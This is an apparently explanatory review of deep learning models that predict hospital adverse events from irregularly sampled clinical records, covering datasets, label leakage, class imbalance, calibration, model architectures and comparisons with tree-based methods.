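# Predicting adverse events from irregular clinical records with deep learning: rare outcomes, biased decisions and reliability

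## The prediction task and the records behind it

An early warning model uses a hospital patient's electronic record, as it grows, to estimate how likely the patient is to suffer an adverse event within the next few hours. The event may be sepsis (in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs), acute kidney injury, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death. The hospital sets an alert threshold, and the system notifies a nurse or doctor when the estimated risk reaches it. The alert is meant to give staff time to start antibiotics or fluids, or to move the patient somewhere with closer monitoring, before the patient's condition becomes critical. Many newer models use deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from past records what tends to come before the event.

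Long before deep learning, hospitals monitored patients for deterioration using scores that a nurse can add up on paper. The National Health Service in England uses the second version of the National Early Warning Score, NEWS2. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), staff record respiration rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. They give each 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs supplemental oxygen. If the total is 5 or 6, a ward doctor or acute team nurse should review the patient urgently, and if it is 7 or more, a team with critical care skills should make an emergency assessment.

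The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives a patient 2 points for 22 breaths a minute and 1 point each for oxygen saturation of 95%, systolic pressure of 108, a pulse of 105 and a temperature of 38.4°C. Being alert adds no points. A patient with these readings who is alert and breathing room air therefore scores 6, enough for an urgent review. The same patient on oxygen would score 8.

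NEWS2 has the advantage that anyone can check the sum, but the score uses only the latest set of readings. A systolic pressure of 108 scores one point whether it has been steady for a week or was 150 an hour ago, so staff have to notice the trend themselves. The weights are also partly a matter of judgement, because the Royal College of Physicians (2017) based them on group discussion and the ranges in existing scores as well as an analysis of a patient database. A learned model fits its weights to past outcomes, and it can use laboratory results, medicines and the whole history of the stay. It outputs the probability of an event within a stated period rather than a number of points.

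### Defining the task

Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, give a formal definition that fits most models of this kind. A patient's record is a sequence of observations in order of time, and each observation has three parts:

observation = (variable, value, time), for example (pulse, 105, 09:10)

At a prediction time T the model may use only the observations with times up to and including T. The prediction horizon h is the span of future time that matters, and the label, the answer the model has to predict, is

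y(T) = 1 if the event falls in (T, T + h], and y(T) = 0 otherwise.

The model estimates the probability that y(T) = 1, given the record up to T. The round bracket excludes T itself because an event that is already happening does not need to be predicted. Suppose a patient has a cardiac arrest at 14:00 and the horizon is 6 hours. Then y(T) is 0 at 07:55 and 1 from 08:00 until just before 14:00. The same patient therefore supplies both negative and positive examples.

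The horizon depends on what staff could do with the warning. Keoliya and colleagues use 1 hour for dangerously high potassium, because it can be treated rapidly. They use 6 hours for transfer from the emergency department to intensive care and 12 hours for death in hospital. A longer horizon leaves more time to act and makes more prediction times positive, but staff then know less precisely when to expect the event.

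The event also needs a rule that a computer can apply to old records, and such rules often include clinicians' actions. Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, define circulatory failure as blood lactate above 2 mmol/l plus either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or the use of any vasoactive drug (a drug that acts on the blood vessels or heart to support the circulation). If a patient's lactate is already raised, a doctor who starts such a drug early makes the recorded event occur earlier. An event such as transfer to intensive care is entirely a decision, and it presumably depends on free beds as well as on how ill the patient is.

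Researchers also differ in whether they count patients or prediction times. Keoliya and colleagues take a single prediction time from each patient episode. Yèche and colleagues predict circulatory failure every 5 minutes with a 12-hour horizon, so one failure can produce up to 144 positive labels, and their training data contain 14.12 million prediction times. Prevalence can therefore mean the share of patients who have the event or the share of prediction times labelled positive, and these can differ widely for the same disease in the same hospital.

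### What a hospital record contains

Hospitals keep records to treat patients and bill them, and researchers later reuse those records. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe such data as "sporadic and noisy". Their database, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, holds vital signs, laboratory results, bacterial cultures, orders, prescriptions, doses given, infusions, urine output, procedures, movements between wards, billing codes, discharge summaries and radiology reports.

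Some of this material did not exist when a model would have needed it. Trained coders assign diagnosis codes after reading the signed notes, so a sepsis code can't be used to predict sepsis during the stay. Including that code in the training inputs would give the model the outcome it is meant to predict, which is an example of label leakage. The problem is subtler for bedside observations, which have both a chart time, when the measurement applied, and a store time, when staff validated it. If a nurse takes a blood pressure at 09:10 and validates it at 09:40, sorting by chart time gives the model a value at 09:15 that the live system may not yet have had.

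The values themselves contain errors. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) left the data in *MIMIC-IV* uncleaned so that they would reflect a real clinical dataset, and warn that some values may be implausible.

Clinical measurements are taken at different and changing intervals. In the emergency department data that Keoliya and colleagues use, monitors record the electrocardiogram continuously, vital signs arrive every minute, and a laboratory test such as sodium comes about every two hours. There are more than 300 types of laboratory test, most of which any one patient presumably never has. Measurements are less frequent on a general ward, and their frequency depends on the patient. The minimum schedule in the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) is one set of observations every 12 hours at a NEWS score of 0, every 4 to 6 hours at 1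 to 4, every hour at 5 or 6, and continuous monitoring from 7 upwards. A patient who worsens from 0 to 5 therefore goes from two sets a day to at least 24. Laboratory tests follow a similar pattern. In *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Irregularly Sampled Medical Time Series*, Sun, Hong and colleagues (2020) note that staff check a variable more often as the related symptom worsens, and stop once it has gone. This is called informative sampling, because the times of measurement carry information about the patient and about what the clinicians thought.

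A record of this sort is very long but mostly empty. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) report a mean of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per admission in MIMIC-III, an older Boston database. When Sun and colleagues arrange MIMIC-III on a regular grid, with a cell for each variable at each time step, about 85% of the cells are empty, and with hourly steps more than 90% are. A blood test done once a day, for example, fills only one of 24 hourly cells.

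An empty cell may mean that nobody measured the variable, or that somebody did but the value never reached the archive. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) pools data from 208 American hospitals, but only 152 of them have any entries in the table of drug infusions. In the other 56, the absence of an infusion probably reflects the hospital's computer system more than the patient's treatment. Hospitals also archive far less data than their bedside monitors stream.

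### The public datasets

Six public datasets come up repeatedly in research on these models. HiRID, from the university hospital in Bern, has 712 variables and the finest time resolution of the intensive care datasets. MC-MED covers emergency department visits and includes the raw waveforms from the monitors. EHRShot is small, but it follows Stanford Medicine patients over several years and beyond intensive care.

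| Dataset | Setting and years | Size | Typical timing | Event prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Intensive care, Boston, 2001–2012 | 53,423 adult stays | Vital signs about hourly | Death in hospital: 11.5% of admissions |
| MIMIC-IV | Emergency, ward and intensive care, Boston, 2008–2022 | 546,028 admissions; 94,458 intensive care stays | Frequent vital signs only in intensive care | Death in hospital: 2.1% of admissions, 11.6% of intensive care stays (2023 release) |
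| eICU | Intensive care, 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | 200,859 stays; 139,367 patients | Charting usually hourly | – |
| HiRID | Intensive care, Bern, 2008–2016 | Over 33,000 admissions | Most vital signs every 2 minutes | Circulatory failure: 4.3% of prediction times; death: 8.7% of stays (training data) |
| MC-MED | Emergency department, 2020–2022 | 118,000 visits; 70,000 patients | Vital signs every minute | Sepsis: 3.6%; new abnormal vital signs: 13.2% |
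| EHRShot | Stanford Medicine, several years per patient | 6,739 patients | Irregular, over years | Very high potassium: 4.0%; very low glucose: 5.9% |

The last column does not give a fair ranking of the datasets. The sepsis figure for MC-MED comes from Keoliya and colleagues, who first narrowed the cohort to patients at risk, so the share among all visitors could be quite different. Not every adverse event is rare. In HiRID, 38.3% of the training labels for respiratory failure are positive. The MIMIC-IV row gives the cleanest comparison because the hospital and event are the same. Patients die in hospital in 2.1% of all admissions and 11.6% of intensive care stays. Four of the six datasets consist largely or wholly of intensive care data or offer frequent vital signs only there, but many early warning models have to work on ordinary wards, where records contain less data and the event is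 rarer.

### A cohort of 10,000 admissions

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 admissions, 200 (2%) have the adverse event, which is close to the share of MIMIC-IV admissions that end in death. For each admission, a model either issues an alert or does not. It issues an alert for 80% of the admissions with the event (its sensitivity) and issues none for 90% of those without it (its specificity). A confusion matrix tabulates these decisions against what happened afterwards.

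| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 true alerts (true positives) | 980 false alerts (false positives) | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 missed events (false negatives) | 8,820 correct non-alerts (true negatives) | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that the event follows, is 160 / 1,140, or 14%. Staff would answer about seven alerts for each event detected. The value is low despite a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% because there are 49 patients without the event for every one with it, so false alerts from a tenth of the larger group outnumber true alerts from four fifths of the smaller one. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 11.6%, as for deaths in the MIMIC-IV intensive care stays, about half of the alerts would be right.

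Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here. The model makes 160 + 8,820 correct decisions, an accuracy of 89.8%. A model that never alerts would be useless, yet it would score 98% because it would be correct for all 9,800 patients without the event. Accuracy gives a false alert the same weight as a missed event, although few clinicians would consider them equally serious.

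Results from eCART, a risk score for ward patients, help show how realistic the cohort is. The score uses a patient's vital signs, blood tests and details such as age to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues applied it to 919,319 past hospital encounters at four American health systems. The score reached the alert level at least once on the ward in 91,131 of them, or 9.9%, close to the 11.4% of admissions with an alert in the cohort. Physicians reviewed the charts of 3,995 encounters with an alert and found true deterioration in 2,480, or 62%. The rest were false alarms, such as a heart rate that jumped because the patient got out of bed.

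The gap between 62% and 14% is large, but the two figures measure different things. The reviewers could read the notes from before and after the alert, and they counted deterioration already under way when the score rose. Positive predictive value depends on what counts as an event, so a stricter count that included only new events within a fixed horizon could well give a lower figure.

The confusion matrix describes a model at one alert threshold, while discrimination and calibration describe its predicted risks. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about one in ten patients given a risk of 10% should have the event. A model can have either without the other. A model that assigned a 2% risk to all 10,000 patients would have the correct average but could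 not rank them. Tripling all of a well-calibrated model's risks, with none passing 100%, would leave the ranking unchanged but make the predicted risks three times too high.

### Three meanings of decision bias

Decision bias is a systematic skew in decisions based on a model. The term covers three faults, and a model can have one without the others.

A model may miss the rare class. In the extreme case, it never alerts, so it misses all 200 events but still has high accuracy. Milder failures are more likely in practice. A model trained on data in which 98% of patients were fine may give almost everyone a low risk, so that few of the 200 cases reach the alert threshold.

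A model may rank patients well and still overstate their risk. Suppose the 1,140 patients with alerts have an average predicted risk of 40%. That implies 456 events, but only 160 occur. This does harm when someone uses the predicted risk itself to choose a threshold, decide on a treatment with side effects or talk to a family.

A model may also make more errors for some groups of patients than for others. Suppose 100 of the 200 events occur in women and 100 in men, and the model flags 90 of the women's events and 70 of the men's. It misses men's events three times as often as women's, but overall sensitivity is still 80%, and the confusion matrix for the whole cohort doesn't show the difference.

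The distinction matters when choosing a remedy because fixing one fault can cause another. Raising every patient's predicted risk would bring more of the 200 events above a fixed threshold. But if the predicted risks were right before, they would now be too high, and the change might not narrow the gap between men and women.

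## How deep models read irregular measurements

Most neural networks need input in a fixed arrangement, such as a table with no empty cells, but a patient's record lists measurements taken at uneven times. Sun and colleagues divide the methods for handling this into two groups. The first puts the record on a regular grid and treats the empty cells as missing data, while the second keeps the original times and uses the gaps between measurements as information. They concluded in 2020 that neither group is better than the other, and many newer designs combine ideas from both.

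Suppose a nurse takes a patient's blood at 06:00 and the lactate is 4.0 mmol/l, which is high. If nobody has repeated the test by noon, a model that runs then has to handle the missing lactate value.

### Hourly bins and the LSTM

The simplest design divides the hospital stay into hours. For each variable, a program takes the mean or median of the measurements in that hour, or carries the last value forward if there are none. A second table, the mask, has a 1 where staff measured the variable and a 0 where the program filled it in. For example, if a patient's lactate was 4.0 at 6 a.m. and staff haven't measured it since, the noon row has a lactate of 4.0 and a mask of 0. Some versions also include the time since the last measurement, which is 6 hours in this example.

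The rows then pass in order through a recurrent network, which processes one row at a time and carries a memory from each row to the next. The usual choice is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. At step t it updates its memory c by

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × c̃(t)

Here c̃(t) is the new content that the network computes from the current row and its previous state. The network also computes the gates f(t) and i(t), which are numbers between 0 and 1. If f(t) is near 1 and i(t) is near 0, the old memory passes through almost unchanged. Nguyen, Tran and Venkatesh (2017), in *Deep Learning to Attend to Risk in ICU*, point out that this suits irregular records because the network can learn to skip a row that holds nothing new. A final layer turns the memory into a predicted risk.

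Binning loses detail. If the systolic pressure reads 150, 90 and 150 within one hour, the mean is 130 and the dip disappears. Someone also has to decide how long to carry an old value forward. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) carries vital signs forward for up to 4 hours, lactate and blood gases for up to 6 hours, and routine tests for up to 24 hours. Under those limits, the patient's 4.0 reading drops out of the table soon after noon, even if the patient's condition hasn't changed.

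Filling gaps with information from the future is a more serious fault. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* (2025) describes an LSTM that updates the risk of death in intensive care every hour. Its preprocessing fills many gaps by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line from the measurement before the gap to the one after it. If lactate is measured before noon and again at 14:00, the interpolated value for noon depends on the 14:00 result, which a live system would not yet have at noon. Bidirectional LSTMs, which also process the record from the last row back to the first, carry the same risk unless the last row is the prediction time.

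The same model shows how much performance can depend on the hospital. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random patient with the event above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main results were between 0.92 and 0.96 on patients from the same database as its training data, but 0.81 and 0.76 when the researchers tested it across databases. Differences in patients and recording habits seem a likelier cause of the drop than interpolation, since the researchers filled gaps the same way in both databases.

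### GRU-D and decaying values

GRU-D, which dates from 2016, replaces the fixed carry-forward rule with one that the network learns. The name stands for "gated recurrent unit with decay", and a gated recurrent unit is a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates. When a variable has no new measurement, GRU-D computes

filled-in value = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × mean

γ = exp(−max(0, w × δ + b))

where δ is the time since the last measurement and the mean is the variable's average in the training data. The network learns w and b for each variable. The max keeps γ between 0 and 1, and with a positive w, γ shrinks as time passes.

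Suppose the mean lactate is 1.8, w is 0.1 per hour and b is 0. At noon, six hours after the test, γ = exp(−0.1 × 6) = 0.55, and the filled-in value is 0.55 × 4.0 + 0.45 × 1.8, or about 3.0. After 12 hours γ is 0.30 and the value is about 2.5. After 24 hours the value is about 2.0. A new measurement replaces the estimate. GRU-D applies a similar decay to its hidden state (its running summary of the patient). It also takes the mask as an input, so it can distinguish a measured 3.0 from an estimated one.

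The formula reflects that an old result is less informative than a new one, but it also moves every patient's estimated value towards the average, whether or not the patient is getting better. After a day without a new blood test, it puts the example patient's lactate at 2.0, the cut-off in the definition of circulatory failure that Yèche and colleagues use, even though the true value might be 6. The network can compensate to some extent because it has the mask, but each variable has one decay rate for all patients, whether they are stable or in shock.

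### Attention over time stamps

The multi-time attention network, mTAND, learns how much each past measurement should count at each moment. Its designers choose a set of reference times, such as every hour. The network converts every time into a vector of numbers, using a straight line and several sine waves whose frequencies it learns. It then scores how well each measurement time t(i) matches a reference time r, and turns the scores s into weights:

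a(r, t(i)) = exp(s(r, t(i))) / Σ exp(s(r, t(j))), where the sum runs over all measurements j of the variable

value at r = Σ a(r, t(i)) × x(i)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the measured values x. If the patient also had a lactate of 2.5 at 02:00, and the weights at noon are 0.2 for that test and 0.8 for the one at 06:00, the value at noon is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.7. The network computes several such averages with different weights and passes them to another network, which predicts the event.

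This weighted average is more flexible than exponential decay. Its weights can follow a daily rhythm, or span several hours for one purpose and a few minutes for another. However, a lone measurement always has a weight of 1. If the only lactate is 4.0, the average is 4.0 at noon and still 4.0 a day later, so it doesn't show how old the measurement is. An average also cannot leave the range of the data, so a later layer has to infer that a lactate rising from 2.5 to 4.0 may be on its way to 5. Kim and Park (2026) also argue in *ReTAMamba* that merging everything at fixed reference points makes it hard to capture fine and coarse patterns together.

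### Records as sets and graphs

Other designs drop the grid and treat the record as a set of triplets, each holding a variable, its value and the time. A variable that nobody measured has no triplet, so no missing values need to be filled in.

SeFT (set functions for time series) passes each triplet of time, variable and value through a small network to get a vector, then combines the vectors in a weighted average. The order of the triplets does not matter because each one includes its time. STraTS (self-supervised transformer for time series) also builds a vector for each triplet, but feeds the vectors to a transformer. A transformer compares every item with every other, so the lactate of 4.0 can get more weight if a low blood pressure is nearby. Raindrop treats each variable as a node in a graph and learns the links between them, so a new lactate result can also update the network's representation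 of blood pressure.

The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of observations, so the 4,579 charted observations of an average MIMIC-III admission make about 21 million pairs for each pass. Kim and Park cite the resulting growth in memory and computation as a reason such transformers are hard to run in real time. SeFT avoids most of this computation by averaging, but a single average then has to preserve the rise from one lactate measurement to the next.

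These designs also need to distinguish between variables, because a reading of 95 is a slightly fast pulse but an almost normal oxygen saturation. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay, using a graph in which each vital sign and laboratory test is a node. Their earlier version put the summary statistics of all variables of a type on one scale and did not label the nodes. The new version gives each variable its own learned vector and its own scale, which raised AUROC from 0.846 to 0.896 on MIMIC-IV patients from 2020–2022 and from 0.699 to 0.809 in the eICU hospitals.

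Uddin and colleagues had previously credited the model's performance partly to separate rules for passing messages along different kinds of link. With the variables labelled properly, a single shared rule performed within 0.005 AUROC of the separate rules, using about a quarter of the parameters. The separate rules may have helped only because they let the old model distinguish vital signs from laboratory tests. The researchers introduced the learned vectors and the separate scales together, so their experiment does not show which of the two was responsible for the result.

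### Continuous-time models

A latent ODE (ordinary differential equation) treats the patient's hidden state h as something that moves continuously. One network reads the measurements and estimates a starting state. Another, f, gives the direction of movement:

dh/dt = f(h, t)

A numerical solver follows this equation in small steps to any time we want a prediction for, such as noon, even if nobody measured anything then.

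In a neural CDE (controlled differential equation), the data drive the movement:

dh = f(h) dX

where X(t) is a continuous curve through the measurements. When the curve rises steeply, the hidden state changes quickly. When it is flat, the state stays still, so designers usually add time itself as one of the variables in X.

These models assume that the patient's state changes smoothly, which suits a slow fall in kidney function better than a doctor starting a drug at 09:00. In a latent ODE, the starting state fixes the whole path, so the model has to estimate that state again when a new measurement arrives. A neural CDE follows a curve drawn through the measurements. If the curve is fitted smoothly through all of them, its shape at noon depends on the test at 14:00, a fault it shares with linear interpolation. Live predictions need a curve that depends only on measurements already taken.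 Solvers are also slow, because they may evaluate f many times between two measurements.

Newer "neural flow" models learn the path directly and avoid the solver. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) included one of them, GSNF, in a large comparison in *TRIAGE*. Their main measure was AUPRC, which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity and equals the prevalence when predictions are random. GSNF's AUPRC was 0.02 to 0.10 lower than GRU-D's on all five datasets. One comparison cannot rule out neural flows in general, but this one provides no evidence that modelling time more faithfully improves predictions.

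### State-space models

State-space models are a recent alternative to both recurrent networks and transformers. At each step they update a hidden state by a linear rule,

h(k) = A × h(k−1) + B × x(k)

Because the rule is linear in h, a computer can process a long sequence in parallel, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the sequence's length instead of its square. In Mamba, a widely used version, A and B depend on the current input, so the layer can keep some items and gradually discard others.

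Mamba alone does not solve the problem of irregular data. When Kim and Park predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours in MIMIC-IV, plain Mamba reached an AUPRC of 0.490, below the 0.515 of an LSTM. Their own model, ReTAMamba, turns each combination of variable and time step into a weighted item before Mamba processes the record. The weight is 1 if staff measured the value. If the program carried it forward from an earlier time step, the weight is exp(−λ × Δ), where Δ is the time since the last measurement and λ is a rate that the model learns for each variable.

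With λ at 0.1 per hour, the noon lactate would keep its value of 4.0 but have a weight of 0.55. GRU-D would change the value itself to 3.0. ReTAMamba then takes weighted averages over windows of one, two and four hours, and adds the number and age of the measurements in each window. It sorts these summaries by time, so that the one-hour and four-hour summaries of the same period are close together. It then keeps only the summaries with the highest learned scores.

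ReTAMamba reached an AUPRC of 0.548 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.528 for the best competitor, Warpformer, a transformer that also works at several time scales. Removing the weights lowered ReTAMamba's AUPRC to 0.516, and removing the sorting lowered it to 0.520. In the eICU data, the learned rates were on average 24% higher for vital signs than for laboratory tests, which makes clinical sense because a pulse reading goes out of date faster than a blood test result. Kim and Park tested the model only on death in hospital, with 17 variables and one prediction per patient, so its performance as an hourly sepsis alarm is unknown.

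### Pretrained record models and language models

The models described so far can all learn from labelled examples of one event at one hospital. A foundation model first learns from a large collection of unlabelled records, typically by predicting hidden or future entries, and researchers then adapt it to particular tasks. In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) traces their development from BEHRT, which pioneered the method for coded records, through Med-BERT, which learned from the records of 28 million patients, to MOTOR, which learns to predict the time until many different events. These models mostly process long histories of codes for diagnoses, tests and drugs, whereas early warning depends on data from the last few hours.

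Some researchers have also pretrained models on intensive care measurements. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, pretrained a transformer on several pooled datasets and then adapted it to predict death in a new one. It beat models trained only on the new data, especially with fewer than 5,000 examples. Zheng, by contrast, argues from evidence on coded records that the advantage of pretraining shrinks when labels are scarce. The two views may not conflict, because hourly measurements differ less between hospitals than code-based tasks differ from one another. However, Jagd and colleagues tested only one outcome and call their model early-stage. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) covers 18 tasks, but it compares its results with figures from earlier papers that used different patients and variables, so its ranking means little.

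Large language models need no special architecture to read irregular measurements. A program writes the measurements out as text and adds a question, such as whether the patient will die or develop sepsis. Prompting the model to reason before it answers helps in many other tasks, but here it can make patients hard to rank by risk. Jang and colleagues tried this on 3,228 MIMIC-III patients with the open model gpt-oss-120b, using the probability of its yes-or-no answer as the risk. The model gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient, which left almost no basis for ranking them. In 72% of cases, the written reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer repeated it.

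TRIAGE, the method that Jang and colleagues propose, removes the verdict. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write out the evidence for one outcome, then the evidence for the other, and then a single symbol, 0 or 1. If l(0) and l(1) are the scores that the model gives the two symbols, then

risk = exp(l(1)) / (exp(l(0)) + exp(l(1)))

The model predicted better when it argued for both outcomes. On the PhysioNet 2012 data, a public set of intensive care stays, this version had an AUPRC of 0.564, compared with 0.534 for a version with no reasoning and 0.431 for one trained to argue only for the correct outcome. These results came before a further round of training, which rewards the model for scoring patients with the event above those without it.

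Averaged over five datasets, the finished TRIAGE model had an AUPRC of 0.574, against 0.555 for GRU-D, and an AUROC of 0.873, against 0.870 for STraTS, the best of the specialised networks on that measure. These differences are small, so the main gain is that TRIAGE explains its predictions, which the older networks do not. The explanations do seem to be connected to the predictions, because deleting the measurements that an explanation cited changed the ranking of patients, while deleting the same number at random hardly did. Only 1.3% of explanations cited something absent from the record. However, TRIAGE must write two arguments before every score, which takes far more computation than running a small recurrent network.

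Without training on the task, GPT-5.1, a general model that OpenAI released in late 2025, did much worse than models trained for it. Its AUPRC was 0.493 on PhysioNet 2012. For predicting sepsis within six hours on PhysioNet 2019, its AUPRC was only 0.093, compared with 0.566 for GRU-D. Stronger general models have appeared since and could do better.

### Deep models against trees and regression

Two older methods remain the standard for comparison. Logistic regression adds up the inputs with learned weights and converts the sum into a probability. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular versions. Neither method processes a sequence, so someone has to summarise the record first. The example patient's lactate might become a last value of 4.0, a mean of 3.25, a minimum of 2.5, a maximum of 4.0 and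 a count of 2.

Early comparisons favoured deep learning. Nguyen and colleagues' bidirectional LSTM reached an AUROC of 0.839 on 4,000 patients from PhysioNet 2012, against 0.791 for logistic regression. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Deep Learning REALLY Outperform Non-deep Machine Learning for Clinical Prediction*, found a much larger gap for sepsis on PhysioNet 2019, which has about 40,000 patients. The larger gap appeared only once the training set reached thousands of patients.

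| Comparison | Task | Deep models (AUROC) | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | Death, PhysioNet 2012 | Bidirectional LSTM 0.839 | – | 0.791 |
| Liao and colleagues, 2022 | Sepsis, PhysioNet 2019 | Convolutional network 0.924 | 0.746 | 0.631 |
| Sadanandan, 2026 | Deterioration within 24 hours, MIMIC-IV | Bidirectional LSTM 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.717 |
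| Kim and Park, 2026 | Death, MIMIC-IV | GRU-D 0.854; ReTAMamba 0.861 | 0.815 | – |
| Uddin and colleagues, 2026 | Death, MIMIC-IV (2020–2022) | GRU-D 0.892; event graph 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.887 |
| Uddin and colleagues, 2026 | Death, eICU, without retraining | Event graph 0.809 | 0.819 | 0.729 |

The convolutional network's 0.18 advantage over the trees in Liao and colleagues' test stands out from the rest, but it may come more from the inputs than from deep learning. They filled missing values backwards as well as forwards, so later measurements entered earlier rows. They also padded all records to the same length with a special value, which could have revealed each record's length to the deep models, while the trees received only summary statistics.

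The results from 2026 are closer but still disagree. Kim and Park, like Uddin and colleagues, predict death in MIMIC-IV from the first 48 hours. GRU-D beats the trees by 0.039 in one test and loses to them by 0.011 in the other. Kim and Park gave XGBoost the filled-in values and masks for 17 variables, but not the time gaps that the LSTM and GRU-D received. Uddin and colleagues gave their trees the last value, mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and count for each of 42 variables. Those summaries contain much of what a recurrent network would have to extract, and the count also reflects how often staff chose to measure. Uddin and colleagues took their GRU-D result from a separate run, so they call that comparison descriptive. Their direct test of the event graph against the trees is stronger evidence, and the trees won on all three MIMIC-IV test sets by 0.007 to 0.011.

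Uddin and colleagues report two errors that made their earlier graph model look better than simple methods. The logistic regression they compared it with used statistics pooled across variables and had an AUROC of 0.769, whereas a properly built regression reached almost 0.89. The graph model's inputs also included the total length of stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. Removing it lowered the AUROC by about 0.02, although another change made at the same time makes this estimate less certain. Each error had a larger effect than the true difference between the graph model and the tree-based models.

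Logistic regression came within 0.02 of the trees in Boston but fell 0.09 behind them in the eICU hospitals, so a comparison at one hospital can make it look like a safer choice than it is. The event graph performed better than logistic regression in the eICU hospitals, and averaging five trained copies of it matched the trees at 0.825 on the stays that had an established severity score.

The case for deep models is clearer when the input contains information that summaries lose. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) compares XGBoost with a neural network on the same table of clinical data, then adds the raw electrocardiogram through a state-space model. For death in intensive care, XGBoost scored 0.842 and the network 0.846 on the table alone, and adding the electrocardiogram raised the network's score to 0.881. For death within one day, the network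 already led XGBoost by 0.893 to 0.820 on the table, and the electrocardiogram added little. In Sadanandan's study, adding radiology reports to the LSTM raised its AUROC from 0.760 to 0.786, a gain similar to that from the electrocardiogram for death in intensive care.

Sadanandan's task is also the closest to a working alarm, with a new prediction every hour and a positive rate of 2.8%. The LSTM beat XGBoost by only 0.011 in AUROC, but the relative difference in AUPRC was larger (0.137 against 0.112). These results should be read with some caution because the paper reports 5.7 million predictions, while its stated rule allows at most 43 hourly predictions for each of 74,822 stays, or about 3.2 million.

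Simple counts are hard to beat for long histories of codes. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) counted each EHRShot patient's diagnoses and drugs over the past year and over all earlier years. They fed the counts to LightGBM or to TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. With each patient's earliest label, the count-based models had the best AUROC on five of eight tasks. A system that had a language model summarise the record did best on the other three, and CLMBR, a transformer pretrained on coded records, did best on none. Most of these tasks, such as predicting a first diagnosis of pancreatic cancer within a year, are very different from predicting a cardiac arrest in the next six hours, but one was predicting transfer to intensive care.

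Tree models can also use the timing of measurements if their inputs include it. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) forecasts the values of intensive care variables rather than adverse events. Its LightGBM model receives seven summaries of each variable, including the hours since the last real measurement. The neural networks in the test received the mask but not those hours, which the paper gives as one reason why the trees did comparatively well on rarely measured variables. Combining models variable by variable reduced the error by a further 3 to 6%, though the gain was not statistically clear on HiRID.

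On ordinary tables of vital signs and laboratory tests, well-built tree models and neural networks now usually score within about 0.01 AUROC of each other. Deep models are more likely to do better when they have thousands of training cases and can use waveforms or text, and pretraining may help where cases are few. Many papers still leave out the comparison with tree models. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025) reports that its transformer and LSTM beat a linear baseline on every task, but trees might have done so too. Jang and colleagues tested TRIAGE against ten specialised networks but not against boosted trees.

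## What a model learns from when things were measured

Several of the models above predict better when they receive the mask, the number of measurements or the time since the last one. These inputs help because staff choose what to measure and when, so a model trained on hospital records learns partly from their judgement.

Suppose a doctor sees a pale, confused patient, suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test at 09:05. The order enters the record at once, the result arrives at 10:00, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at noon. A model trained on thousands of stays like this one learns to associate lactate orders with sepsis. For the next such patient, its predicted risk rises when the doctor orders the test, almost an hour before the result arrives.

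Whether doctors ordered a test can greatly change a patient's estimated risk. In the cohort of 10,000 admissions, suppose doctors order lactate for 150 of the 200 patients who go on to have the event and for 850 of the 9,800 who do not. Knowing only that lactate was ordered then raises the estimated risk from 2% to 15% (150 of 1,000), and knowing that it was not ordered lowers it to about 0.6% (50 of 9,000).

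Statisticians split this signal into two parts, as *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) explains. Informative presence means that sicker people have contact with clinicians more often. Informative observation means that the clinician's decision to measure something during that contact depends on the patient's health in ways the record doesn't fully capture.

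Researchers can also accidentally bias a dataset toward sicker patients by excluding those with too few laboratory results. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and found that those with severe disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

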